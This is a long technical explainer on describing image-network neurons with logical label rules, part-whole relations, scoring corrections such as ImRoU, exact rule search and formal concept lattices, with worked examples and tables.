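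Well-chosen comparison images can help distinguish a part from its whole without relying on location. The pictures that strongly activate a neuron often show the same kind of object. If a wheel detector's pictures all show cars, a labelling method is pushed towards "car". *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) therefore adds pictures that resemble these but barely activate the neuron. For the wheel detector, they could be cars with hidden wheels, so that comparing the two groups points a model towards "wheel". The pictures would still have to include bicycles to show whether the neuron responds to wheels without a car.

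### Kinds of part, and when a part of a part is not a part

In *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations*, Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann (1987) sorted the relations that English speakers express with "part of" into six kinds. They distinguished the kinds by whether the part's function fixes its place in the whole, whether the part is the same sort of thing as the whole, and whether it could in principle be separated from the whole.

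| Kind | Example | Place fixed by function | Same sort of thing | Separable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component of an object | handle of a cup | yes | no | yes |
| Member of a collection | tree in a forest | no | no | yes |
| Portion of a mass | slice of a pie | no | yes | yes |
| Stuff of an object | steel in a bike | no | no | no |
| Feature of an activity | paying when shopping | yes | no | no |
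| Place in an area | oasis in a desert | no | yes | no |

In *An empirical taxonomy of part-whole relations*, Chaffin, Herrmann and Winston (1988) asked people to sort examples into groups of their own choosing and found three major types: parts, such as a cup's handle; stuffs, such as the cup's china; and phases, such as adolescence in growing up.

Several of the six kinds appear in image labels. Wheels are components of cars, steel is a stuff that cars are made of, and trees are members of forests. All three relations produce the same kind of nested masks.

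Masks also don't separate parts from contents. Winston and colleagues distinguish being part of something from being surrounded by it. Wine in a cooler, for example, is not part of the cooler. They count a refrigerator as an optional part of a kitchen, since some kitchens have none and some refrigerators are elsewhere. The scene label "kitchen" covers both the refrigerator and a cat asleep on the floor, though the cat is not part of the kitchen.

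People also don't reliably distinguish parts from kinds without instructions. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) attributes the confusion to the fact that both relations divide a thing up and include the result in it. For example, a table is a kind of furniture, but people can also call it a part of the furniture.

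The kinds matter most when relations form a chain. A carburettor is part of an engine and the engine is part of a car, so the carburettor is part of the car. Simpson's arm is part of Simpson and Simpson is part of the Philosophy Department, but the arm is not part of the department. LibreTexts' *Part Whole Relations* poses the same puzzle with a musician's hand and an orchestra. Winston and colleagues argue that the inference fails because "part" changes its meaning from component to member. They hold that a part of a part is always a part of the whole if "part" keeps one meaning. They give an example for each of the fifteen pairings of the six kinds and judge the conclusion invalid every time.

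Some of their verdicts are open to dispute. They say "this tree is part of Germany" does not follow from the tree's belonging to the Black Forest and the forest's belonging to Germany, but many speakers would probably accept that conclusion. They also discuss the claim that a statue's head is part of a museum's collection, which sounds perfectly acceptable. They answer that the claim may be true but does not follow from the head's being part of the statue and the statue's being part of the collection.

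If an annotator outlines the whole department in a group photograph, every pixel of Simpson's arm lies inside the outline, even though the arm is not part of the department. Winston and colleagues rank three relations from strongest to weakest: being a kind of something, being part of it and being located in it. A chain that mixes these relations supports only the weakest one it contains. For example, if a wheel is part of a bike and the bike is in a garage, then the wheel is in the garage, but it is not part of the garage. However many masks are nested, they establish only that one thing is located in another.

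### Why scene labels fill the rules

Scene labels are the extreme case of a whole that covers too much, and Harth (2022) measured how often they appear in rules. Harth used the same kind of network as Mu and Andreas, a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, and searched for a three-label rule for each of the 512 neurons in its last hidden layer. Harth compared neurons and labels on the network's grid of 49 cells per image. A label counted as present in a cell if it covered at least 100 of the cell's 256 pixels, so a small part could be missed entirely, while a scene label always filled all 49 cells.

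When rules were scored by IoU, 460 of the 512 contained at least one scene label, and 118 contained only scene labels. But a given neuron did not activate at all on about 95% of images, and on the rest it mostly fired on a small region. Neurons whose rules had three scene labels behaved almost exactly like neurons whose rules had none, so the labels did not reflect a response to whole scenes.

The low threshold for adding a label with OR explains much of this. At an IoU of 0.05, the threshold is 4.8%, which for a scene label means an average of 2.3 of the 49 cells in each picture. A neuron that fires on three cells around the sink in each kitchen can therefore acquire the label "kitchen", even though it doesn't fire on the other 46.

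Harth's corrected score subtracts some of the overlap that a label would get by chance. For neuron mask N, label mask M and images I, it is

ImRoU(N, M) = Σ ( |N ∩ M ∩ I| − r · |N ∩ I| · |M ∩ I| / |I| ) / |N ∪ M|,

where the sum runs over all images and the bars count cells. The name stands for "intersection minus random intersection over union". The subtracted term is r times the overlap to expect if the label's cells were scattered at random over the image. Harth then divides by the highest score that the neuron's mask allows, which does not change the ranking of labels for that neuron.

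In Harth's example, a neuron fires on 14 of an image's 49 cells, a label covers 21, and the two overlap on 7 cells. Random placement would give an overlap of 14 × 21/49, or 6. With r = 0.75, the image contributes 7 − 0.75 × 6 = 2.5 to the sum, instead of the 7 it adds to an ordinary intersection.

Adding a scene label to the example shows how the correction can change the winner. The scene label covers all 49 cells and shares all 14 with the neuron, which is also what chance would give, so its contribution is 14 − 10.5 = 3.5. If this were the only image, the scores before the final division would be:

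| Label | Intersection | Union | IoU | ImRoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local label | 7 | 28 | 0.25 | **0.089** |
| Scene label | 14 | 49 | **0.29** | 0.071 |

With r = 1, every scene label would score zero regardless of the neuron's activity, which is why Harth chose a smaller value. The penalty grows with the share of the image that a label covers, so it also lowers the score for "car" when a car fills the frame, though less than it lowers the score for "street".

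### Connectors for neighbouring things

Harth also gave the search three new connectors, none of which belongs to ordinary logic:

- "A WITH B" holds in a cell that contains A if B occurs anywhere in the same image.
- "A CLOSE TO B" requires B within about two cells of A.
- EXPAND enlarges a single label by adding every cell that has at least three neighbours with that label.

"Wheel WITH car" thus combines the two levels of labelling. It picks out wheels by their position but only requires a car somewhere in the image, so the wheel of a bicycle parked beside a car qualifies. "Wheel AND car" requires the wheel to lie inside the car. None of the connectors means "part of". La Rosa and Gilpin listed co-occurrence, exclusion, relative position and hierarchy as the relations that earlier work had put into such rules.

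The table gives the number of rules by how many of their three labels were scene labels.

| Connectors | Score | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, AND NOT | IoU | 52 | 146 | 196 | 118 |
| AND, OR, AND NOT | ImRoU | 331 | 153 | 23 | 5 |
| With the three additions | IoU | 120 | 197 | 136 | 59 |
| With the three additions | ImRoU | 398 | 100 | 14 | 0 |

Scene labels took 58% of all places in the first row and 14% in the second. Harth designed ImRoU to discourage them, so this fall does not show that the new rules describe the neurons better. The third row is more informative because it still used IoU, which does not specifically penalize scene labels, yet their share fell to 42%. Once the search could describe a local pattern more closely, it chose labels for the whole picture less often.

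Even so, the fit remained poor, and Harth considered two possible reasons. The neurons might combine familiar concepts in ways that the connectors cannot express, or they might respond to things that nobody had labelled. To find out, two people did the algorithm's task themselves, for two neurons each. For each neuron, they studied images and the neuron's true masks for 40 minutes, then drew the masks they expected on 60 new images and described the neuron in words. They beat the algorithm on all four neurons, scoring about 27% higher on average. Each participant could see the algorithm's masks for one of their neurons, but this did not help.

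Their descriptions support both explanations. One neuron seemed to respond to "the front left pocket of a pool table" and to rectangles on the front of things. A rule would need a connector like LEFT OF to describe the pocket and labels for shapes to describe the rectangles. Another neuron seemed to respond to places where someone could sit within reach of a table, which neither CLOSE TO nor any label captures. The study is too small to show whether missing connectors or missing labels matter more, and it used only images in which the neuron fired somewhere, which makes the task easier.

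The pool-table pocket suggests one reason why "pool table" was the best single label for fifteen of Mu and Andreas's neurons. If the vocabulary has no labels for a pool table's pockets, cushions or legs, neurons that respond to different parts could all get the label "pool table".

### How many neurons detect parts?

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, started from parts rather than neurons. For each of 105 labelled parts from 16 kinds of object, such as a cow's head or a car's wheel, they tested whether any neuron or group of neurons in AlexNet could detect it. The network had been trained to find objects, without any part labels.

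Several features of the test made it easier for neurons to score well. A neuron in the last convolutional layer responds to an area that covers most of an object, so a separate procedure learned to shrink and shift that area to fit each part. Without this adjustment, the average score of the best single neurons fell from 19.0 to 6.1 out of 100. Another procedure searched for the best combination of neurons. The researchers also looked only inside boxes drawn around objects of the right kind, and used pictures from the network's training.

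They counted a part as having emerged if the best combination reached an average precision above 30%, which requires a detector both to find many examples and to avoid firing elsewhere. Only 34 of the 105 parts passed. Horse torsos scored 72.3% and aeroplane engines 7.0%. When they ignored false alarms and checked only whether a combination found more than half of a part's examples, 71 parts passed. So for many parts, some neurons responded to the part but also to much else.

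In a second experiment, people looked at the ten pictures of each kind of object that most activated a neuron. They judged that 59 of the labelled parts emerged, along with 29 that the dataset did not label. Looking only at the strongest responses is a much easier test, and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suspect that it led earlier researchers to overestimate how common part detectors are. For a given kind of object, only 7% of neurons responded consistently to one of its parts, compared with 40% of the few neurons that mattered most for recognising the object.

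Some of the neurons were true wheel detectors, responding to wheels on both cars and bicycles. Another fired on wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats, so anyone who looked only at cars would have called it a wheel detector. All three parts touch the ground, so the neuron may have detected something about that position that the part labels didn't cover.

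Parts were less prominent in an AlexNet trained on scenes, which scored 18.1 on average, than in one trained to find objects, which scored 24.2. Rule-based descriptions have mostly covered scene-trained networks, so a shortage of part labels in the rules may partly reflect what those networks learned. It may also reflect the size of parts, since smaller parts tended to emerge less.

### Part detectors in newer models

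AlexNet and ResNet-18 are old networks, so the 34 parts are weak evidence about current image models. But recent studies of vision transformers usually train a second network to extract features from the model's activations, so their results concern those features, not single neurons.

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) builds such a network on DINOv2, a later version of DINO. The network assigns every position in an image to exactly one of 1,024 learned concepts, using at most 16 concepts per image and no human labels. One test used a region showing some part to search for the same part in other images, including images of other kinds of object. The first result was correct 79.7% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many) and 43.9% for a control based only on which part labels occur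 together. In a study with 120 people, participants matched a *DisParQ* concept to the right region of a new picture 69% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

DINOv2's activations evidently contain much information about parts that transfers between kinds of object. But Pardyl and colleagues trained their concepts to divide each image into separate regions, and the features of sparse autoencoders, which may overlap, did worse. The result does not imply that an ordinary neuron in the model would pass the bicycle test.

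In another recent attempt, *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to group DINOv2's activations into objects and parts without labels, one starting with objects and the other with parts. The networks located only 2.2% and 1.7% of the labelled parts in a test collection. When a located part could be checked against its object, the pairing was right at least 96% of the time, but fewer than 1% of all the parts could be checked this way.

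The networks may still have found structure despite the low figures. A chair can be treated as one object, as a back, a seat and four legs, or as many surfaces and edges. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues note that nothing in the training favours the division that annotators chose. AlexNet showed a similar mismatch on a smaller scale. It had separate neurons for the belly and back of animals, but the dataset had a single label, "torso", for both.

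Benou and Riklin Raviv tested whether a network could learn which parts go with which wholes. They trained one sparse autoencoder on whole-image activations and another on patches, then learned a sparse set of links that predict the whole-image features from the patch features. For 11 broad categories, such as birds, they compared the links with a list of each category's parts. In their better set-up, the links included 89% of the true pairs, and 90% of the links were correct. Links based only on which features occur together included 63% of the true pairs, and 83% of those links were correct.

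Learned links recovered the list better than plain co-occurrence did. But the comparison included only features matched to labelled parts, such as wings, heads and tails. A feature for sky would also help predict "bird", and the test could not count that link as an error.

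## How overlapping labels mislead the search for a rule

A rule can also mislead because the search missed a higher-scoring one, and overlap between labels makes this more likely. If no two labels share a pixel, joining them with OR adds up their hits and misses. But if labels overlap, the rule may already include some of a new label's pixels, so what that label adds depends on the labels chosen before it.

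Take an invented dataset with only six positions:

| Position | Labels | Neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dining room, table | fires |
| 2 | dining room, table | fires |
| 3 | flower | fires |
| 4 | table | silent |
| 5 | dining room, flower | silent |
| 6 | dining room, flower | silent |

"Table" has an IoU of 2/4, "dining room" 2/5 and "flower" 1/5. Adding "OR flower" to "table" brings in one hit and two misses, which leaves the score at 1/2. Adding it to "dining room" brings in the same hit but no new misses, because "dining room" already covers those two, and the score rises to 3/5. The ratio of new hits to new misses determines whether an OR term raises the IoU, and when labels overlap, that ratio depends on the existing rule as well as the term.

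The best rule of three labels here is "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR table". It picks out positions 1 to 4 and scores 3/4. Beam search builds rules one label at a time, so it can reach this rule only through "flower AND NOT dining room", which picks out position 3 alone and scores 1/3. Several other pairs look better at that stage:

| Rule of two labels | IoU |
|---|---|
| dining room AND table | 2/3 |
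| dining room AND NOT flower | 2/3 |
| dining room OR flower | 3/5 |
| table OR flower | 1/2 |
| flower AND NOT dining room | 1/3 |

A beam search that keeps four candidates discards the pair it needs, and no rule built by extending those four can score above 2/3. The search cannot go back to the discarded pair.

### Finding the best rule with certainty

Measuring how often this happens with real neurons requires knowing the best rule for each neuron. Plain beam search takes about a tenth of a second to score a rule, and at that speed, scoring every rule of three Broden labels would take more than fifty years for one neuron. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025, revised 2026) describes a search that finds the best rule without scoring most of the candidates.

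They start by separating positions that carry exactly one label from positions that carry several. The IoU of a rule is then

IoU = (H₁ + H₂) / (|N| + M₁ + M₂),

where |N| is the size of the neuron mask, H₁ and M₁ are the rule's hits and misses at positions with one label, and H₂ and M₂ are its hits and misses at positions with several. In the six-position example, "table" has two hits at positions with several labels and one miss at a position with one label, which gives 2/(3 + 1).

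This is the same IoU as before, but the split shows where the uncertainty lies. Each operator has a predictable effect on positions with one label:

- OR keeps all of them from both sides, so their hits and misses add up exactly.
- AND removes all of them, since a position with one label cannot satisfy two.
- AND NOT keeps all of those on the left-hand side.

A rule's hits and misses have to be estimated only at positions with several labels, and only if the two sides of the operator overlap. La Rosa and Gilpin illustrate this with "dog OR white". At positions with one label, "dog" has no hits and one miss, and "white" has one hit and one miss, so the rule has exactly one hit and two misses there. At positions with several labels, each concept has two hits and one miss, so the rule has two hits and one miss if these are the same positions for both concepts, or four hits and two misses if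 they are all different.

Suppose this neuron fires at ten positions in total. The rule's IoU is then at most 5/13, or 0.38, which combines the most hits with the fewest misses, and at least 3/14, or 0.21. The rule may be unable to reach either extreme, but the search needs only upper and lower bounds on the true score.

The search uses these limits to discard candidates in bulk:

1. Count the hits and misses of every label, separately for positions with one label and with several.
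2. For each label, calculate a ceiling and a floor for the IoU of the rules that could grow from it.
3. Take the highest floor. Some rule is certain to score at least that much, so drop every candidate with a lower ceiling.
4. Pick the candidate with the highest ceiling. If it is incomplete, extend it with every label and operator and estimate the results. If it is complete, calculate its exact IoU and use the counts to correct the estimates for similar candidates.
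5. Continue until no remaining candidate has a ceiling above the best score found.

In one illustration, four labels have ceilings of 0.82, 0.71, 0.69 and 0.62 and floors of 0.23, 0.31, 0.18 and 0.27. The highest floor is 0.31, so the procedure keeps all four labels but can discard any candidate with a ceiling below that. Unlike beam search, it can return to a label that looked weak at first, as long as the label's ceiling is high enough. To save time, it estimates most candidates from totals for the whole dataset and makes tighter, image-by-image estimates only for the promising ones.

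The guarantee covers the rules that this kind of search can build. La Rosa and Gilpin keep the usual assumptions that a rule uses each label at most once and grows by one label at a time. A neuron that fires on cars except for their black wheels would need the rule "car AND NOT (wheel AND black)", which this kind of search cannot build.

### How often beam search misses the best rule

La Rosa and Gilpin timed the searches on 50 randomly chosen neurons from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. They allowed up to three labels per rule and used a beam width of five and the usual neuron mask, which covers the top 0.5% of activations. Their three probing datasets differ in the number of labels and in whether the labels overlap.

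| Dataset | Labels | Overlap | Rules whose exact IoU the new search calculated | Seconds per neuron, new search | Seconds per neuron, plain beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 25 | none | 1 | 0.08 | 2.8 |
| ADE20K | 847 | none | 1 | 91 | 450 |
| Broden | 1,198 | frequent | 47 | 5,768 | 5,929 |

Without overlap, the estimates were accurate enough that the search calculated only one exact score per neuron. With Broden, whose labels overlap, it calculated 47 exact scores on average, after estimating about 128 million candidates. It still took no longer than plain beam search, but a beam search guided by the same estimates took only about two minutes per neuron.

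La Rosa and Gilpin then compared the rules from beam search with the best rules on Broden. The networks included AlexNet, DenseNet (another convolutional network) and EfficientViT, a vision transformer designed for speed. The last column of the table leaves out rules that differed in structure but had the same score.

| Network | Rules that differed | Different labels | Same labels, different score | Same labels, same score | Share of all rules with a lower score |
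|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 9% | 76% | 6% | 17% | 7% |
| AlexNet | 23% | 93% | 5% | 2% | 23% |
| DenseNet | 39% | 73% | 0% | 27% | 28% |
| EfficientViT | 26% | 67% | 25% | 8% | 24% |

La Rosa and Gilpin summarise this as 10–40% of rules being suboptimal. The figure for DenseNet is 39%, but more than a quarter of those rules score exactly the same as the supposedly better ones, so beam search missed a higher score for about 28% of neurons. The figures also depend on how many rules the search keeps. Mu and Andreas kept ten in their original description of the method, and a wider beam should miss fewer higher-scoring rules.

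These results don't isolate overlap as the cause, because La Rosa and Gilpin report run times for Cityscapes and ADE20K but no miss rates. Beam search can miss the best rule even when labels are disjoint. Suppose a neuron mask has 100 pixels. Label A covers 30 pixels inside the mask and 50 outside it, while B and C each cover 19 inside and none outside. A scores 0.20 and the others 0.19. A beam of one keeps A and ends with "A OR B", at 0.33, although "B OR C" would score 0.38. A beam of two would find "B OR C" in this case.

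The rules themselves are better evidence that overlap matters. La Rosa and Gilpin list the first nine differing rules for each of ResNet, AlexNet and DenseNet, without selection. Of the 27 best rules, 25 contain AND or AND NOT, which have no useful effect when labels are disjoint. Eleven share a structure in which a third label restricts two labels joined by OR.

One ResNet neuron shows why that structure is hard to find. The best rule is "(table OR chair) AND dining room", with an IoU of 0.051. Beam search returned "(table AND dining room) OR lamp", with 0.045. To reach the best rule, the search has to keep "table OR chair", but this pair also covers tables and chairs in offices and restaurants, so it probably scores poorly. "Table AND dining room" scores well enough to be kept. The search then cannot add only the chairs in dining rooms, because it adds one label at a time and "OR chair"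 would add all chairs. It adds "lamp" because that is the best single label left. In eight of the eleven cases, beam search likewise returns a rule that combines one half of the best rule with something else.

### Different words for nearly the same score

The best rules usually score only slightly higher. Among the ResNet neurons whose rules differed, the mean IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077. The 2025 version of the paper, which has slightly different counts, gives a rise from 0.077 to 0.083 for ResNet, 0.045 to 0.047 for AlexNet and 0.039 to 0.041 for DenseNet.

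The averages conceal a wide range. In ten of the 27 listed cases, the best rule scores more than 10% higher than the one from beam search. In nine, the gain is below 2%, and some of these rules would lead a reader to quite different conclusions:

| Rule from beam search | IoU | Best rule | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (house AND NOT manufactured home) OR roof | 0.1632 | (house AND NOT outdoor garage) OR roof | 0.1633 |
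| bed OR ball pit OR pillow | 0.0610 | (bed AND NOT brown) OR ball pit | 0.0611 |
| butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat | 0.0687 | (pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop | 0.0691 |

A reader might conclude from the left-hand rule in the last row that the neuron responds to raw meat, and from the right-hand rule that it responds to pink things, including mountains at sunset. A difference of 0.0004 is a poor reason to prefer one interpretation, because a slightly different set of images could easily reverse the order and change the guaranteed best rule.

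The new search therefore ensures that the reported rule has the highest score in this dataset, but many differently worded rules may score almost as high. La Rosa and Gilpin acknowledge that very different rules can have similar scores and suggest returning every rule whose score is within a chosen distance of the best. Such a list would show which labels keep appearing. For example, "butcher's shop" is in both rules in the last row, so it deserves more confidence than "rubble" or "mountain".

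Two rules with different labels sometimes describe much the same thing. For one DenseNet neuron, beam search found "attic AND NOT floor AND NOT bed" and the new search found "(wall OR ceiling) AND attic", both of which pick out the upper parts of an attic.

The differences also matter less for neurons that no rule describes well. Eleven of the 27 best rules score below the detector cut-off of 0.04, and seven of those come from DenseNet. That network's high miss rate may partly reflect neurons with many equally poor descriptions. La Rosa and Gilpin advise against using the exact search on such neurons, which also take the longest to search. As one option, they propose running beam search first and then refining only the rules that pass the cut-off.

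### Clauses that the data never test

Two rules can also have identical scores but make different predictions. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". The exclusion removes flowers in dining rooms but has no effect on ball pits, because "ball pit" and "dining room" are both scene labels, and La Rosa and Gilpin found that they never occur together in the dataset. Yet the rule seems to imply that the neuron responds to ball pits unless they are in a dining room.

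The new search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same mask and IoU. La Rosa and Gilpin consider this rule the correct one because part of the other rule is unverified. It is less misleading, since it applies the exclusion only to flowers. But for a ball pit in a dining room, the rule from beam search predicts that the neuron will not fire, and the new rule predicts that it will. The dataset contains no such picture, so both predictions are untested.

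The new search arrived at the clearer version because of how it chooses among equivalent wordings, not because that version scored higher. It checks some equivalent ways of writing a rule and continues with the one whose ceiling is lowest. A more reliable way to find untested clauses is to apply an exclusion to each part of the rule separately. For example, "ball pit AND NOT dining room" has the same mask as "ball pit", so the exclusion does nothing there.

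Collecting more photographs might not help, because if each can have only one scene label, even a photograph of a ball pit in a dining room would be labeled either "ball pit" or "dining room". To test the clause, annotators would have to allow two scene labels per photograph or label the ball pit as an object.

When labels are nested or disjoint, several other rules contain terms that are redundant or that make the whole rule empty. In the following table, every "dog" pixel is also an "animal" pixel, and no pixel is both "dog" and "cat".

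| Rule | What it picks out | What a reader might wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| animal OR dog | animals | dogs matter more than other animals |
| dog AND animal | dogs | being an animal is an extra condition |
| dog AND NOT animal | nothing | the neuron responds to dogs that are not animals |
| cat AND NOT dog | cats | dogs keep the neuron from firing |
| cat AND dog | nothing | the neuron responds where cats and dogs overlap |

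The two empty rules score zero, so the search will never choose them over a rule with any hits. Each of the other three scores the same as the simpler rule inside it, so whether it appears in the results depends on how the program handles ties. La Rosa and Gilpin's search excludes "cat AND NOT dog" by recording in advance which pairs of labels share no pixels and giving such rules zero. This check doesn't catch the ball-pit rule, because "ball pit OR flower" as a whole does overlap with "dining room".

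A check for logical equivalence would simplify "dog OR dog" to "dog", but it would not catch the redundancy in "animal OR dog", because that depends on all dogs being animals. A program could detect this redundancy by also recording which masks lie inside others. Formal concept analysis, a mathematical method for studying tables of objects and attributes, offers a more general way to group equivalent rules.

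Other terms, such as "river" in "water OR river", only look redundant. The best rule for one DenseNet neuron is "food OR sconce OR patty", which probably includes "patty" because the "food" mask leaves out the pixels labelled "patty".

Terms that are almost redundant are harder to catch. If annotators missed the "animal" label on a few dog pixels where the neuron fires, "animal OR dog" would score slightly higher than "animal". The search would then select the longer rule for its higher score, and a check for identical masks would miss it. Reporting how many pixels each term adds or removes would expose such cases and show how little data supports some exclusions.

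### Rules for several ranges of activation

All these problems arise for a single neuron mask made from the highest activations. Clustered Compositional Explanations, a 2023 method from La Rosa and colleagues, repeats the search for several ranges of activation. It sorts a neuron's non-zero activations over the whole dataset into five clusters of similar values. Each cluster covers the range from its lowest to highest activation, and the positions in that range form a separate neuron mask. Beam search then finds a rule of up to three labels for each mask.

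Running five searches per neuron would take hours with the original procedure, so La Rosa and colleagues added estimates that let the search skip most candidates. For one mask, it calculated the exact IoU of 129 rules on average, instead of about 39,700. The search is guaranteed to find the best rule only among those the beam can reach. La Rosa and Gilpin later compared the two kinds of search on the highest of the five ranges for 50 DenseNet neurons, and 33% of the rules from beam search were not the best. The problem is therefore not limited to the top 0.5% of activations.

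For the lowest activations, many neurons received nearly the same rules, such as "black OR blue OR grey" or "black OR blue OR sky". To test whether these neurons really detect colours, La Rosa and colleagues applied the method to untrained networks, which have learned nothing. Every activation range in these networks received rules of this kind. They therefore call them default rules, meaning rules the search converges to when activations are random, and describe the ranges that receive them as unspecialised.

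A short calculation explains why the defaults consist of colours. Suppose a neuron fires on a random share p of all pixels and a rule covers a share c of them. The expected overlap is pc, so the IoU is about pc/(p + c − pc). This increases with c, so the search will choose whichever rule covers the most pixels. Colour labels cover many pixels, and different colours hardly overlap, so joining three of them with OR is an efficient way to cover an image.

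These rules can have high scores. If a neuron fires on a random third of all pixels, a rule that covers half of all pixels has an IoU of about 0.25. In a ResNet-18, La Rosa and colleagues found a mean IoU of 0.27 for the lowest activation range and 0.09 for the highest, even though the lowest range was almost always unspecialised. A cut-off of 0.04 means little for such large masks, and comparing a rule with the default rules from an untrained network is more informative.

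The table shows the share of 128 randomly chosen neurons whose rule for each range was a default.

| Network | Range 1 (lowest) | Range 2 | Range 3 | Range 4 | Range 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93% | 37% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| DenseNet-161 | 5% | 60% | 95% | 30% | 5% |

The networks differ because ResNet-18 sets negative activations to zero, while the DenseNet layer in this test keeps them. In both networks the unspecialised range is the one near zero, so it is the lowest range in ResNet-18 and the middle range in DenseNet. Some rules begin with default labels and end with a specific concept. La Rosa and colleagues suspect that these rules come from clusters whose boundaries are in the wrong place.

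An unspecialised range can still affect the network's predictions. When La Rosa and colleagues masked the activations in the lowest range of ResNet-18, the prediction changed 9.7% of the time, compared with 13.8% for the highest range. A default rule means the search found no specific concept in the vocabulary that fits those activations better than broad colours do. The activations may still carry information that three labels cannot express.

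Separate rules for different activation ranges reveal behaviour that a rule for only the top 0.5% of activations misses. In ResNet-18, lower activations often matched general labels such as "building" or "sky", and higher ones matched particular objects. Lower activations also tended to surround higher ones in the image, so a rule for a lower range may describe an object's surroundings. One neuron responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. When La Rosa and colleagues judged all five rules of each neuron together, they considered about 85% of 128 neurons polysemantic, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found for the highest activations alone. They caution that these judgements are subjective. The figure is also higher partly because the test is stricter, since a neuron counts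 as coherent only if the rules for all its ranges are related.

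## Concept lattices: which rules the data can tell apart

Formal concept analysis can find rules that always score the same because they pick out exactly the same pixels. Rudolf Wille developed it in the early 1980s to study tables of which objects have which attributes. For neuron descriptions, the objects can be images or pixels, and the attributes are the labels in the probing vocabulary.

The following table has six images and nine labels. A cross means the label applies to something visible in the image, so "leg" covers animals' legs as well as table legs.

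| Image | dog | cat | fish | car | bicycle | table | animal | leg | wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × | | | | | | × | × | |
| 2 | | × | | | | | × | × | |
| 3 | | | × | | | | × | | |
| 4 | | | | × | | | | | × |
| 5 | | | | | × | | | | × |
| 6 | | | | | | × | | × | |

### From labels to images and back

The method uses two maps, and mathematicians write both with a prime:

- If A is a set of images, A′ is the set of labels that all of them share. For example, {1, 2}′ = {animal, leg}.
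- If B is a set of labels, B′ is the set of images that have every label in B. For example, {animal, leg}′ = {1, 2} and {dog}′ = {1}.

The second map gives the mask of an AND-rule, since {dog, leg}′ contains exactly the images that fit "dog AND leg".

Applying one map after the other gives the closure of a set. Only image 1 has the label "dog", and its labels are "dog", "animal" and "leg", so {dog}′′ = {dog, animal, leg}. The closure adds every label that appears on all images labeled "dog". Taking the closure again adds nothing.

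A formal concept is a pair (A, B) with A′ = B and B′ = A, where A is a set of images, called the extent, and B is a set of labels, called the intent. Researchers who describe neurons already use "concept" for a single label, so "node" is a less confusing name for the pair. The table has twelve nodes.

| Extent (images) | Intent (labels they all share) | Nodes directly above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | none | none |
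| 1, 2, 3 | animal | all images |
| 1, 2, 6 | leg | all images |
| 4, 5 | wheel | all images |
| 1, 2 | animal, leg | "animal" and "leg" |
| 1 | dog, animal, leg | "animal, leg" |
| 2 | cat, animal, leg | "animal, leg" |
| 3 | fish, animal | "animal" |
| 4 | car, wheel | "wheel" |
| 5 | bicycle, wheel | "wheel" |
| 6 | table, leg | "leg" |
| none | all nine labels | the six single images |

Nine labels give 512 AND-rules, one for each set of labels, including the empty set. Of these rules, 491 fit no image, and the other 21 share eleven nodes. "Dog", "dog AND animal" and "dog AND leg" all fit only image 1, so they belong to the same node. All three score 1 for a neuron that fires only on image 1, and 0.5 for one that fires on images 1 and 3. Correlation, or any other measure that compares masks, would also score them equally.

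Researchers could therefore report the whole intent beside the rule the search returned. A reader who sees "dog", with a note that every matching image is also labeled "animal" and "leg", knows that nobody has tested the neuron on a dog without visible legs.

Data mining researchers who looked for goods that customers buy together used "closed itemsets" to reduce the number of combinations. These itemsets are the same as the intents of formal concept analysis (Kwuida and Ignatov, 2021, *On Interpretability and Similarity in Concept-Based Machine Learning*).

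The nodes are also ordered. One node lies below another if its extent is a subset of the other's, so its intent contains all the other's labels and usually more. The node for images 1 and 2 lies below both "animal" and "leg". This is possible in a lattice, but in a tree the node could be placed under only one of them.

Any two nodes have a meet, the largest node below both, and a join, the smallest node above both. The extent of the meet is the overlap of the two extents, so the meet of "animal" and "leg" contains images 1 and 2. The extent of the join is the closure of the two extents combined. For "dog" and "fish", the combined extents contain images 1 and 3. The only label these images share is "animal", which image 2 also has, so the join contains all three. An ordered set in which every pair has a meet and a join is called a lattice, hence the name concept lattice.

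### A dog with hidden legs

An implication B → C holds in a table if every image with all the labels in B also has all the labels in C (B′ ⊆ C′). Both "dog → animal" and "dog → leg" hold in the six images.

If we add image 7, a dog lying in long grass with its legs hidden, labeled "dog" and "animal", then "dog → leg" fails but "dog → animal" still holds. The lattice gains a thirteenth node, with images 1 and 7 as its extent and "dog" and "animal" as its intent. "Dog" and "dog AND animal" move to the new node, and "dog AND leg" stays with image 1. For a neuron that fires on both dogs, "dog" and "dog AND animal" are still tied, with a score of 1, while "dog AND leg" now scores 0.5.

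No correctly labeled photograph can break the remaining tie, but the lattice does not distinguish it from ties that a new photograph could break. "Cat → animal" and "cat → leg" both still hold among the seven images and look the same in the table, although a cat with hidden legs would refute the second. Like the masks, a lattice shows which inclusions hold in the data but not which follow from the meaning of the words.

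*FCA using the Concept Explorer in 2024* (2024), a guide to a program that draws concept lattices, has a similar example from astronomy. In its table of planets, every medium-sized planet is far from the sun and has a moon. This implication holds in the table, but it doesn't follow from the meaning of "medium-sized".

Every valid implication in a finite table follows from a minimal list. For the seven images, the list has thirteen entries. Six start from a single label:

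- dog → animal
- cat → animal and leg
- fish → animal
- car → wheel
- bicycle → wheel
- table → leg

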